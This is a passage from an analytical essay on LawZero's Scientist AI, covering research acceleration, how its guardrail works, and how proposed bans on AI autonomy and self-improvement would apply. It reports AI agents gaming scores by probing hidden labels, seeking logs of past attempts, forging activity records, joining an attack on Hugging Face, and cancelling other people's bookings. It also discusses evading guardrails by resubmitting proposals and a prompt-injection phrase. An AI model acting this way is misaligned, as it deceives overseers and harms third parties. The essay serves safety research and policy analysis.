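| Analyse | Judge whether the test measured the right thing | Person, with the Explainer's suggestions |
| Communicate | Write the paper | Person |

Suppose the whole experiment takes a researcher 40 hours without AI: 8 for deciding and designing, 14 for writing code, 8 for running it and repairing failures, 6 for analysis and 4 for the paper. If Scientist AI saved 6 hours of design and 3 of analysis, the researcher would need 31 hours and would be only about 1.3 times as fast. Writing code, running it and repairing failures would take up 22 of those hours. Even if design and analysis took no time, the researcher would need 26 hours.

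Scientist AI could save more time by making some experiments unnecessary. If better choices let the laboratory settle its question with five experiments instead of ten, the total time would fall from 400 hours to 155, making the work about 2.6 times as fast. Savings of this size have some precedent. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern cites statistical work in which well-chosen designs beat naive ones by 50% or more, and notes that trials which check their results as they go can often stop after a fraction of the usual sample. Those gains are for problems where everyone agrees on what to measure, and alignment researchers often disagree about that.

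### What research agents deliver

Current agents are strongest in the phases that Scientist AI would leave to people. In September, OpenAI found that its researchers' agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code, and increasingly provided technical help and monitored training runs. Very little of their output was high-level planning.

OpenAI updated its measurements in November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement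 may have come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks to delegate.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that researchers OpenAI interviewed also criticised the agents' research judgment. They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although agents helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that the human advantage in ideas would last.

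Scientist AI would therefore work better alongside today's agents than in place of them. It might supply some of the judgment they lack, but it would not replace their coding. In a survey by OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents. The question was hypothetical, but the answer gives a rough idea of how much a laboratory would lose under a ban.

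The most direct evidence about alignment comes from Anthropic, which announced its first results with automated alignment researchers in April 2026 (*Automated Alignment Researchers*). *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the full account. The agents worked on training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. This problem stands in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. A method's score is the share of the performance gap between the weak model and the strong model that it closes. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that gets it to 75% scores 15 / 20 = 0.75.

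Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000. Two people working 40-hour weeks would take ten weeks to work 800 hours, though an agent's hour isn't really equivalent to a person's.

The result has limits. Although the best idea also worked on mathematics and coding data, another failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. The agents also cheated in ways nobody had predicted. Some worked out the correct labels by changing one answer at a time in their submissions and watching the score.

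In a second Anthropic project, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on ten problems, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. They proposed training methods, tested them on small models and built on one another's results. The best methods reduced all ten problems on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger.

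Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers also spent up to eight hours each developing methods for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour and the people closed 20%. The comparison favoured the agents, because their result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Yueh-Han and colleagues therefore see the results as a reason to divide the work, with people choosing the tests and refining what agents find.

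But the ability to try 150 methods is also the main reason the agents are useful, and people would struggle to match it even with excellent advice. In the August study, an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Scientist AI would have to make each human experiment far more valuable to make up for that difference.

### Ideas in advance and ideas along the way

Both Anthropic projects offer evidence on whether a system that only suggests ideas can match one that tries them out. In early development runs, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. This worked much worse than letting agents develop ideas as they went. Many of the ideas sounded principled but failed in practice, and agents that had committed to them in advance wasted computing power on them when they would otherwise have switched to something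 else after the first bad results.

A laboratory could avoid part of this problem by asking Scientist AI for new suggestions after each result. That would work best when results arrive slowly. In machine learning, useful clues often appear in log files every few minutes, and a person would have to notice each one, add it to the context and ask again.

The agents also did badly with rigid procedures, performing worse under a fixed workflow of proposing, planning, coding, testing and analysing than with no prescribed workflow. Without one, they would first run a quick, cheap test of the assumption behind an idea. Wen, Qiu and colleagues didn't confirm these early findings at full scale, but the findings are a warning for a design that relies on fixed code to organise the research. Ranking experiments by information gain per dollar would help, because a cheap test of a doubtful assumption scores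 well. But it wouldn't repair a failed training run, whereas an agent can read the logs, change a setting and try again.

The evidence is mixed on whether variety, the main attraction of GFlowNets, helps research. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave each of nine agents a different research direction, the team improved faster and ended with better results than nine agents without directions, which soon converged on a few approaches. In the later project, the breadth of the agents' ideas did not correlate with their progress, and starting them from human ideas made no difference.

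Originality seems easier to get. Yueh-Han and colleagues ran two more agents that could use an idea only if a language model judged it novel enough. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for flattery and from 42 to 66 for power-seeking, while human ideas scored 36 and 41. Scientist AI could combine a generator and a judge in the same way without running any experiments, but someone would have to run experiments to find out which of the novel ideas were good.

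Many scientists already use AI to help form ideas. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose directions when they were exploring. Once they were developing a specific question, they usually supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Scientist AI would fit easily into this practice of refining and evaluating scientists' own ideas.

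### When the loop becomes an agent

The simplest way to speed up the cycle is to remove the person from it. Suppose the laboratory automates its tampering research gradually. At first, a researcher approves each test. Later, she approves a list of fifty tests and lets code run them in order. Finally, she lets the code update the probabilities after each test, choose the most informative remaining test and run it.

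That last change turns the code around the Predictor into an agentic scaffold, which LawZero's safety case doesn't cover. The whole system now chooses actions to reduce uncertainty, and it can act by running code.

It would be a very limited agent if it could only pick from fifty approved tests on a small model in a sealed environment. The risk grows if it can also write its own tests and code. (Whether a law would treat the two versions differently is a separate question.)

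Dividing the work among components doesn't change this. In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) describe Albert, a system they built at the British research funder ARIA. One language-model component proposes hypotheses and experiments, another chooses among them, and a third carries out the chosen experiment without inventing a plan of its own. This division resembles the one proposed for Scientist AI and helps people see which step went wrong. But Albert is still an autonomous agent, because it runs for up to 24 hours with no person involved.

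Rowstron and Chadha tested Albert in five simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws. In its best runs with GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world but no more than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics. In early runs, some versions looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing the experiments.

This is a particular danger for a loop whose goal is to reduce uncertainty. The quickest way to become certain about a model's behaviour may be to find the answer in a file, or to alter the model to make it easier to predict. Bengio and colleagues recognise that a system designing experiments might tamper with its sources of information, and suggest excluding such actions from the experiments it may consider. That is feasible for fifty approved tests but hard for an open-ended system. The agents in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' study, for example, kept getting round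 each new fix.

### Whether tools lose to agents

Gwern's essay argues that AI systems which only give advice will lose out to systems that act, partly for economic reasons. If a person accounts for half the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed of the process. As the AI improves, the person causes a larger share of the delay and eventually becomes a source of errors. In chess matches where people teamed up with computers, the humans at first improved on the computer's choices, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes.

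The essay also argues that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look at, what to compute and which data to collect will learn faster than one that can't. Gwern counts optimal experiment design as one of these forms of agency, so by that definition LawZero's experiment generator is already slightly agentic. Bengio and colleagues would reply that it pursues no goal in the outside world. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides think that choosing data well speeds up learning. But it matters in practice, because Scientist AI can learn from the experiments it chooses only as fast as people can run them.

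Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can't be worse than a tool, since it can always choose to do nothing except answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent does what its users want. Bengio and colleagues consider that assumption unsafe in alignment research, where an untrusted agent might help design a future system and hide a back door in the code. People would have to check all its work for sabotage, which would use up some of the time the agent saves. If LawZero's arguments hold, people would need to check Scientist AI's work only for honest mistakes.

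A ban would considerably weaken the economic argument. Gwern concedes that regulation may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but predicts that the pressure to use them will remain. If every laboratory obeyed the ban, none would lose to a rival with agents, and Scientist AI would only have to be better than the other permitted tools. Work on making AI more powerful would also slow, giving alignment researchers more time.

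None of this applies to laboratories that ignore the ban or work in countries without one. They would keep the advantage of agents, which is growing. In a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, people had eight hours to speed up a training script with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

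Laboratories that comply would feel the pressure too, because connecting a ranked list of experiments to a program that launches them takes very little code. Scientist AI might even recommend making this connection. *Tools want to become agents*, a short LessWrong post, points out that when people ask an AI for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the AI itself. The most effective plan may be to let the AI act on its own, and the reader would then have to reject advice that could well be correct.

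## Guarding other AI systems

An AI's advice to let agents act on their own would be easier to accept if a separate system checked each action first. LawZero wants Scientist AI to do that checking. LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that developers can attach to existing models, according to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*. Such a guardrail could make agents safe enough for a laboratory or a regulator to accept, but it would not help a laboratory that has to give up its agents.

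### How the guardrail decides

The guardrail works in four steps:

1. An agent proposes an action, or the Predictor produces an answer that the scaffold might release.
2. The scaffold asks the Predictor how likely a particular harm is if the action or answer goes ahead. The system's designers have named this harm in advance.
3. The scaffold asks how likely the same harm is if nothing goes ahead.
4. Ordinary code compares the two probabilities and blocks the action or answer if the difference is too large.

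In their 2026 safety case, Bengio and colleagues measure the difference in log-odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds, or logit, are the natural logarithm of the odds. The rise in risk is

Δ = max(0, logit Q(H | c, do(release)) − logit Q(H | c, do(withhold))).

H is the harm and c is the context, which can include earlier queries. As before, "do" marks an action rather than evidence. The scaffold withholds the answer if Δ is at least α, a threshold that people set.

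LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor's answer is 55%. The scaffold then obtains an estimate of the probability that giving the user this number would cause one of the listed harms. The estimate is 30%, so the user receives "noprediction" instead. LawZero gives no figure for the risk if the user gets no answer. If it were 1%, answering would multiply the odds of harm by about 42 (a log-odds increase of 3.75, from −4.60 to −0.85).

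The formula covers answers, but a similar check works for actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor would estimate how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness. Depending on the estimates, the system could install the patch, ask for more checks or a person's approval, or take a safer action instead.

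### What a relative threshold implies

The rule depends on how many times larger an action makes the odds of harm, not on how much harm it adds. For example, with invented numbers, one action might raise the probability of a harm from 0.1% to 0.3%, and another from one in a million to three in a million. Both increase the log-odds by about 1.10, so a threshold of 1 would block both. But a million actions of the first kind would cause about 2,000 extra harms, and a million of the second would cause two.

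This strictness makes sense if the harm is a pandemic but not if it is a short website outage. The rule is also lenient when harm is already likely. With the same threshold of 1, an action could raise the probability of harm from 50% to 73% and still go ahead. The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues had a simpler rule that blocked any action whose probability of harm exceeded a fixed level. Designers could apply both rules together.

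Rare harms also require very precise estimates. Suppose the correct probabilities are 0.1% and 0.3%, but the Predictor returns 0.2% for both, an error of 0.1 percentage points each time. The measured rise is then zero and the action goes ahead. An error of 5 percentage points, which would hardly matter for many research questions, would make the comparison meaningless. If the Predictor overestimated both probabilities by the same factor, the errors would cancel, but nobody has shown that its errors follow this pattern.

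Bengio and colleagues recommend choosing α conservatively to allow for such errors. They also set a floor under the probabilities to keep the log-odds finite, so the guardrail cannot detect differences in risk below that floor. If the floor were one in 100,000, for example, the rule would treat probabilities of one in a million and three in a million as the same and would allow the riskier action.

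### The 2024 result

The Predictor's estimate is an average over all the explanations that fit the data, so it can look acceptable even if one plausible explanation predicts disaster. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) looked for a more cautious estimate that the true probability of harm would rarely exceed.

Suppose each member of a committee has a different theory of the world, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If all the theories are equally plausible, the committee must use the most pessimistic member's estimate to be sure it doesn't underestimate the risk. If some theories are far less plausible than others, it can give them less weight.

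The paper turns this into two results. The simpler one assumes that the observations are independent and come from the same source. It uses the theory for which plausibility multiplied by the predicted probability of harm is highest. With enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory's prediction, but the result doesn't specify how much data is enough.

The second result also holds when the data change over time, as they do when an agent's own actions produce them. It ranks the theories by plausibility and keeps each one that has at least a certain share of the combined probability of itself and the theories above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm that any of these theories predicts. An invented example with four theories:

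| Theory | Probability given the data | Share of the total so far | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 4% |
| C | 8% | 8% | 50% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% |

If the minimum share is 10%, only A and B remain and the estimate is 4%. If it is 5%, C remains as well and the estimate is 50%. The ordinary average is 7.6%, so the "cautious" method can be less cautious than the average if the minimum share is too high.

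The guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ if the minimum share is smaller than δ times the true theory's prior probability. For 99% confidence and a prior of one in a million, the minimum share would have to be below one in 100 million. The guardrail would then have to account for almost any far-fetched theory that predicts disaster. The result also assumes that the true theory is among those considered, that the probabilities are exact, and that somebody has already specified the harm.

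Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options with uncertain rewards. The agent starts by treating 1,024 hypotheses about how the rewards work as equally likely. A reward above a certain level causes an explosion that ends the game, so the agent's goal conflicts with safety. They averaged the results over 10,000 games of up to 25 rounds.

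The guardrail rejected almost every action when the minimum share was very low, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With a high minimum share, it rejected very little and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the ordinary average, and sometimes had both more explosions and less reward. The guardrail that used the ordinary average prevented all explosions when the permitted risk per action was low.

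This is mildly encouraging for the 2026 design, which also uses an average. But the game was simple enough for a computer to calculate the probabilities exactly, and the truth was certain to be among the possibilities considered. The 2024 guarantee doesn't cover the 2026 rule, because an average can be lower than the true risk.

### Who chooses the harm

A guardrail checks only for the harms on its list. Lu and Bengio recount how an Australian man asked an AI agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found it could cancel other people's reservations in the booking system and removed the person at the front. The man immediately asked it to undo this, but it couldn't. A guardrail that checked for cyberattacks on infrastructure would probably have allowed the cancellation. One that checked for "any unfair effect on another person" might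 have blocked it, but might also have blocked many harmless actions.

Bengio and colleagues leave the definition of harm to the designers. They concede that a definition able to withstand a powerful optimizer would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They argue that the designers' definition needn't be perfect, because it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not what the Predictor learns. But with a poor definition, the guardrail could still let serious harm through.

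A safety rule can also be ambiguous. Under the 2025 proposal, Scientist AI would consider several interpretations of the rule and could block an action that violated any plausible one. This is safer than relying on one interpretation, but it blocks more actions.

Designers must also decide whether to check harms separately or together. Suppose they define a single harm as "a server outage or a pandemic", and an outage has a 5% probability whatever the agent does. An action that raises the probability of a pandemic from one in a million to one in a thousand would increase the log-odds of the combined harm by only about 0.02. The action would pass under almost any threshold, so the pandemic needs a separate check.

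Each of these checks needs its own threshold because the formula doesn't include how bad a harm is or how useful the action would be. The designers have to choose the thresholds, since the Predictor can't decide how much risk is acceptable. A company that sells agents would have a commercial reason to set high thresholds.

### Small risks that add up

Each check covers one action, but an agent may take thousands. In the 2024 game, there were many explosions even when the guardrail used the true probabilities, if it allowed a 10% risk per action. If every action carries that risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 rounds is 1 − 0.9^25, or about 93%.

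A threshold on log-odds has the same problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.1, and each of 100 steps raises the log-odds of harm by just under that amount. If the increases add up, the total is almost 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. A harm with an initial probability of one in a million would end up at about 2%, even though every step passed the guardrail.

Including earlier steps in the context helps the Predictor recognise where a series of actions is heading. But at each step, the rule compares going ahead with stopping now, so the baseline already includes the risk from earlier steps.

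Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and define a second threshold for the whole period of use. They state that obeying the first threshold doesn't guarantee obeying the second, so someone must check or assume that the overall risk is acceptable. They suggest a risk budget as one remedy. If the total allowance were 1 and the system took 100 steps, each step could use 0.01. The Predictor would then have to detect a 1% change in the odds of a rare event, which seems very demanding. They leave more flexible budgets to future work.

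Risks can also build up across agents. According to Lu and Bengio, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work independently exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared software service in 2026. About 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A guardrail that checked one message at a time might have passed most of the messages, so it would have needed to monitor the agents as a group.

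### When blocking does harm

Under the rule, doing nothing counts as the cautious choice. Suppose the patch in the example cuts the chance of a break-in from 20% to 2% but raises the chance of an outage from 0.5% to 5%. The log-odds of an outage rise by about 2.3, so a guardrail that checks only for outages would block the patch and leave the system open to attack. If the harm were defined as "an outage or a break-in", the guardrail would allow the patch, because it reduces the overall risk.

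Combining harms therefore helps in this case but would hide the danger in the pandemic example, so no single way of grouping harms works for every decision.

Stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting, for instance when an agent is moving a hospital's records to a new database. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a threshold needs separate analysis where withholding is risky, and that agents need a conservative default action. Somebody would have to design that default for each kind of work. A research agent in a sealed environment could simply save its files and pause.

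False alarms are another problem. Suppose agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which one is dangerous, and the guardrail catches 99% of dangerous actions but also blocks 1% of safe ones. It would raise about 100 false alarms a day. At five minutes each, a person would need more than eight hours to review them, and might well be inattentive when the dangerous action came up.

The 2024 paper lists excessive caution as an open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict that harmless actions are harmful. The paper suggests having a mentor show the agent examples of harmless behaviour, which would give the guardrail evidence that these actions are safe.

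The checks also take computing power. Checking one action for ten separate harms would require 20 probabilities. If the Predictor used its slow mode and averaged 50 draws for each probability, it would have to be called at least 1,000 times per action. A laboratory could use the fast mode for routine actions, but would then need a reliable way to recognise them.

### Stronger agents and deceptive inputs

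The 2025 proposal requires the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards, because a guardrail can't block a danger it doesn't recognize. This is hard for LawZero, whose Predictor would have to keep up with the best agents of much richer companies.

A guardrail as capable as the agent it checks may not be enough if the agent can try again. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one in 1,000 dangerous actions. If the errors were independent, an agent that tried 1,000 different versions of a dangerous action would have about a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Even without intending to deceive, an agent rewarded for finishing its task could learn which proposals get approved, much as the idea generator in an earlier experiment learned what its judge overrated.

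Bengio and colleagues asked in 2024 how to ensure that an agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. In 2025 they conceded that more research is needed to know whether a guardrail could guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals. They expect stronger guarantees to require limits on how developers build the agent. Limiting how often an agent may resubmit a blocked proposal would also help, although it would slow legitimate work.

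Other attacks use the text that the guardrail receives. For example, an attacker might hide "ignore all previous instructions" in a web page. LawZero argues that this would have little effect, because the Predictor isn't trained to follow instructions and would treat the sentence as a record that somebody wrote it. This is an advantage over using a chatbot as a guardrail. But LawZero says the question needs more study, and the safety case doesn't cover adversarial queries.

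False evidence is harder to handle. If an agent writes "all tests passed", the Predictor can treat this as a claim that may be false. But contextualization treats a program's output as fact. Lu and Bengio report that some of the OpenAI agents had developed ways to make an activity record show a different command from the one they ran. If the pipeline labelled such a record as fact, the Predictor would reason correctly from false evidence.

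The 2024 paper discusses a similar problem. As long as the recording system works, "harm occurred" and "harm was recorded" fit the data equally well, so one can't tell from the data which of them a guardrail has learned to predict. The cautious method can keep both theories and treat interference with the records as a harm in itself, which might let it stop the first attempt. Lu and Bengio propose a more practical defence, in which a separate monitor would receive copies of the agent's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel. The monitor would be harder for the agent to notice because it would never query the agent or write to storage that the agent can access.

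The 2025 proposal suggests rejecting contradictory questions and those with extremely improbable premises. The second restriction could be awkward for alignment researchers, who often want to know what a system would do in a situation that has never occurred.

### Tests so far

LawZero has not published a test of a guardrail built on its Predictor. The 2026 safety case contains no experiments, and the 2024 game involved neither a language model nor a real agent.

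Tests of other guardrails give some reason for caution. *GuardSet-X* (2025) evaluated 19 guardrail models and found that they tended to specialise in particular fields. Newer versions covered more kinds of risk but did worse on common ones. The title of *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) is a more direct warning for LawZero, whose guardrail would also work by prediction.

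LawZero's first guardrail will probably be a fine-tuned language model, which the safety case doesn't cover. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that such a guardrail would not be perfectly reliable. The Logic reports that LawZero hopes to work with companies such as the Canadian AI developer Cohere to build its methods into their models.

A useful first test would compare this guardrail with existing ones on the same agent actions, measuring how many harmful actions each catches at a given rate of false alarms. Testers could then repeat the test after the agents have had time to adapt. Estimates for rare catastrophes are much harder to test, because checking a probability of one in a million requires observing millions of similar cases. Testers would have to check the estimates for minor harms instead, such as deleted files, and hope that the results carry over.

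### Uses in alignment research

One use is to screen experiments. Suppose a laboratory wants to train a small model to deceive people so that it can test methods for detecting deception. The harm in question is that the model escapes from the laboratory's computers. In this example, with invented numbers, the risk of escape is one in 100,000 without the experiment, one in 1,000 if the model has internet access, and two in 100,000 if it runs in a sealed environment. The log-odds rise by 4.6 with internet access and by 0.7 in the sealed environment. A threshold of 1 would block the first design and allow the second, and the researchers would see that internet access was the problem.

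The 2025 proposal also has Scientist AI act as a guardrail during training, when it would evaluate the agent, invent test situations, point out dangerous behaviour and suggest safer changes. Developers could then pause a run before the agent had any access to the outside world. They would have to be careful about using the guardrail's scores as a reward, because the agent might learn to score well without becoming safer.

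Scientist AI might help most by making limited agents acceptable. It can't write or run code for an experiment, but it could check an agent that does. Suppose a research agent takes 2,000 actions a day in a sealed environment. A person who spent one minute reviewing each action would need more than 33 hours. If Scientist AI approved 98% of the actions and referred the other 40 to the person, the person's reviews would take 40 minutes.

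This arrangement would be easiest to justify for an agent with few tools, no internet access and a fixed computing budget, since the Predictor would have fewer consequences to foresee. Bengio and colleagues consider narrow agents a promising case for a guardrail but warn that even narrow systems could collude.

Preventing harm doesn't ensure good research, however. In Anthropic's experiment, some agents worked out the correct labels from their scores. This endangered nobody, so a guardrail against catastrophes would not have stopped them. To catch them, the laboratory would have had to define "a score that doesn't reflect real performance" as a harm. It would need similar checks for selective reporting and for code that subtly favours one result, and people would still have to review the conclusions.

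The time savings also depend on letting the guardrail software approve most of the agent's actions. That might not satisfy a law that requires human approval at each significant step.

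## Bans on autonomy and self-improvement, applied step by step

If a guardrail approves 98% of a research agent's actions, people have reviewed only the other 2%. Whether that would satisfy a law on autonomous AI depends on the law's exact words. Most proposals so far are a sentence or two long, and small differences in wording change whether Scientist AI would be allowed.

### What the proposals forbid

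In March 2024, scientists from China and the West met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). The resulting *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (IDAIS, 2024) sets out five limits. The first is that AI must not have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people give "explicit human approval and assistance". The same condition applies to an AI that builds new systems at least as capable as itself. Bengio signed the statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’*.

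Under this wording, people must assist as well as approve, and a researcher who just clicks "approve" on every change to a model has hardly assisted. The limit also covers what a system is able to do, so a system that could retrain itself unaided would exceed it even if it never retrained itself.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan for preventing human extinction published later in 2024 by the campaign group ControlAI, has a broader condition that AIs must not improve other AIs. Taken literally, this applies even if humans approve the improvement or the improved system is much weaker than the one that improved it.

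Two academic proposals are about agents. In one, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024), Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They define such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a goal better over a long period. They make no exception for human approval, because they think a capable enough agent could recognise a safety test and behave well until it was over.

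*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, a 2025 paper by Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face, ranks systems by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, calls tools, and decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. Mitchell and her colleagues oppose only the highest level and accept systems over which people keep some control.

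In September 2026, the US congressman Ro Khanna announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act. Stan (2026) reports in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that it would outlaw recursive self-improvement and models that independently rewrite their central goals or the systems that contain them and can shut them down. Both bans would last until the government has safeguards in place and one of its agencies has given permission. A laboratory's own staff could not grant that permission. Stan's account is based on a summary, so the bill's wording may differ.

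The same month, AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement "until it can be done safely". The signatories want a common threshold that independent experts verify. Under their approach, a laboratory would need evidence of safety even if a person approved each step.

"Recursive self-improvement" has no settled meaning, however. Isidore (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns that AI could soon escape human control* that Anthropic uses "full recursive self-improvement" for AI that can develop itself without human involvement. Fortune (2026) defines the term more broadly, as AI taking over meaningful parts of the work of designing and training its successors. If Scientist AI designed half of its successor and people built it, only the broader definition would apply.

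Two other American bills stop short of a ban. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have a federal centre track how well AI systems do AI research. It would also let evaluators ask companies how much of this work their AI does without human review (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*). A California bill would cap the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories may devote to recursive self-improvement (Focal News, *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). The first bill would not restrict how LawZero uses Scientist AI, and the second would probably not apply to LawZero.

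### Eight uses under three kinds of rule

The table applies the stricter proposals to eight possible uses of Scientist AI. The "autonomy rules" are those proposed by Cohen and colleagues and by Mitchell and colleagues. A finished law would define its terms, and those definitions could change some of the answers.

| Use | Autonomy rules | Beijing red line | No AI improving AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a query | Permitted: the output is only a probability | Permitted: no system changes | Permitted for a question about a drug, doubtful for one about a training method |
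| Propose hypotheses | Permitted: people decide what to do with them | Permitted: no system changes | Doubtful if the hypotheses are about how to make a model better |
| Rank experiments | Permitted for single experiments, doubtful for plans covering years | Permitted: people run the experiments | Doubtful if the experiments are meant to improve a model |
| Block an action without a human | Permitted, but a law requiring human approval could forbid the actions it lets through | Permitted: blocking improves nothing | Permitted, unless developers use the blocks to train the agent |
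| Run experiments in a loop | Probably permitted with a short list of approved tests, forbidden if the system writes and runs its own code | Permitted if the loop can only measure other models | Forbidden if the loop makes models better |
| Prepare the Predictor's next training data | Permitted if people start and review the work | Permitted only if people approve and assist | Forbidden: better data make a better Predictor |
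| Retrain on data gathered after deployment | Permitted if people start the training | Permitted if people approve and assist, forbidden if it is automatic | Probably permitted if people chose the data, doubtful if the Predictor did |
| Design a successor | Permitted for advice, doubtful for a long-term plan | Permitted only if people approve and assist | Forbidden |

The first three uses easily pass the autonomy rules because people decide what happens next. Under a rule against AI improving AI, whether a use is lawful depends on what the researchers ask the Predictor, so an inspector couldn't tell by examining the Predictor and would have to read their questions.

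Some questions are hard to classify even then. A laboratory that asks whether a model hides its coding mistakes is only measuring, but it will want to retrain the model if it does.

Ranking experiments could also fall under the proposal by Cohen and colleagues, because its definition doesn't require an agent to carry out its own plans. LawZero's experiment generator already favours the tests predicted to be most informative. Ranking complete two-year research programmes might count as long-term planning, though choosing the next day's test hardly would. If it did count, the proposal would apply to a system that was also capable enough.

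A guardrail ranks low on the scale used by Mitchell and colleagues, because its estimate only determines which of two branches of a program runs. But in the earlier example, the guardrail lets 1,960 of the agent's 2,000 daily actions go ahead without a person seeing them. If the law requires human approval at each significant step, the laboratory has to argue that none of the 1,960 was significant, and it would be relying on the Predictor to judge that too.

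A guardrail could also help enforce a ban. Bengio and colleagues suggest checking for harms such as escape from human oversight, for instance when a system copies its weights to an outside server. The Beijing statement forbids almost the same thing. A laboratory could therefore define crossing that red line as the harm to check for and have the guardrail block any action that made it much more likely.

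The two kinds of rule would prohibit different versions of the loop. The proposal by Mitchell and colleagues would prohibit a loop that can write and run new code, such as one that writes its own code to measure deception. A ban on AI improving AI would allow that loop, because measuring deception doesn't improve a model. It would prohibit a loop that tried fifty approved settings to find the one that made a model most honest, which the first proposal would allow because the loop writes no new code.

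### When the Predictor helps to make the next Predictor

Contextualization, the sorting of training records into claims and facts, will take a lot of work, and the current Predictor could do some of it for the next one. Suppose it relabelled a million claims as facts because it gave each a probability of 99%. Even if it were perfectly calibrated, about 10,000 would be false, and the next Predictor would treat them as certain.

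LawZero's requirements rule this out, since only measurements, program outputs and proven theorems should count as factual observations. The Predictor could more safely point out suspicious records for people to check. That would also fit the Beijing wording, because people would do part of the work. It would still break a literal ban on AI improving AI, since the checks are meant to improve the next Predictor.

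Retraining on new data is more ordinary, and LawZero would allow it as long as the new data are held until the next training run. A laboratory might put a Predictor into service in January, collect the results of 500 experiments that the Predictor helped choose, and train a new one in December. If people check the results and run the training, this is much like any software update. If a program adds the day's results every night and starts a new training run by itself, the system crosses the Beijing red line because nobody approves or assists.

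Both laboratories could follow LawZero's rules. Each nightly run would use a fixed dataset, and no run would need to reward the Predictor for the effects of its answers. So a Predictor can satisfy consequence-invariance while being part of a system that illegally improves itself.

The safety case also barely covers a series of such runs. Its mathematics assumes that a Predictor's released answers cannot have influenced the data that Predictor was trained on. But an earlier Predictor's answers could have influenced that data, for example by determining which 500 experiments people ran. The safety theorem applies to one training run at a time, so it doesn't limit how far the tenth generation could drift from the first.

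The hardest case is the third use that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025, which is helping people build superintelligent AI. The Beijing statement would permit this if people approved the work and took a real part in it. Under Khanna's bill, building a single successor might not count as recursive, but building a chain of successors, each helping design the next, almost certainly would. The laboratory would then need the new agency's permission.

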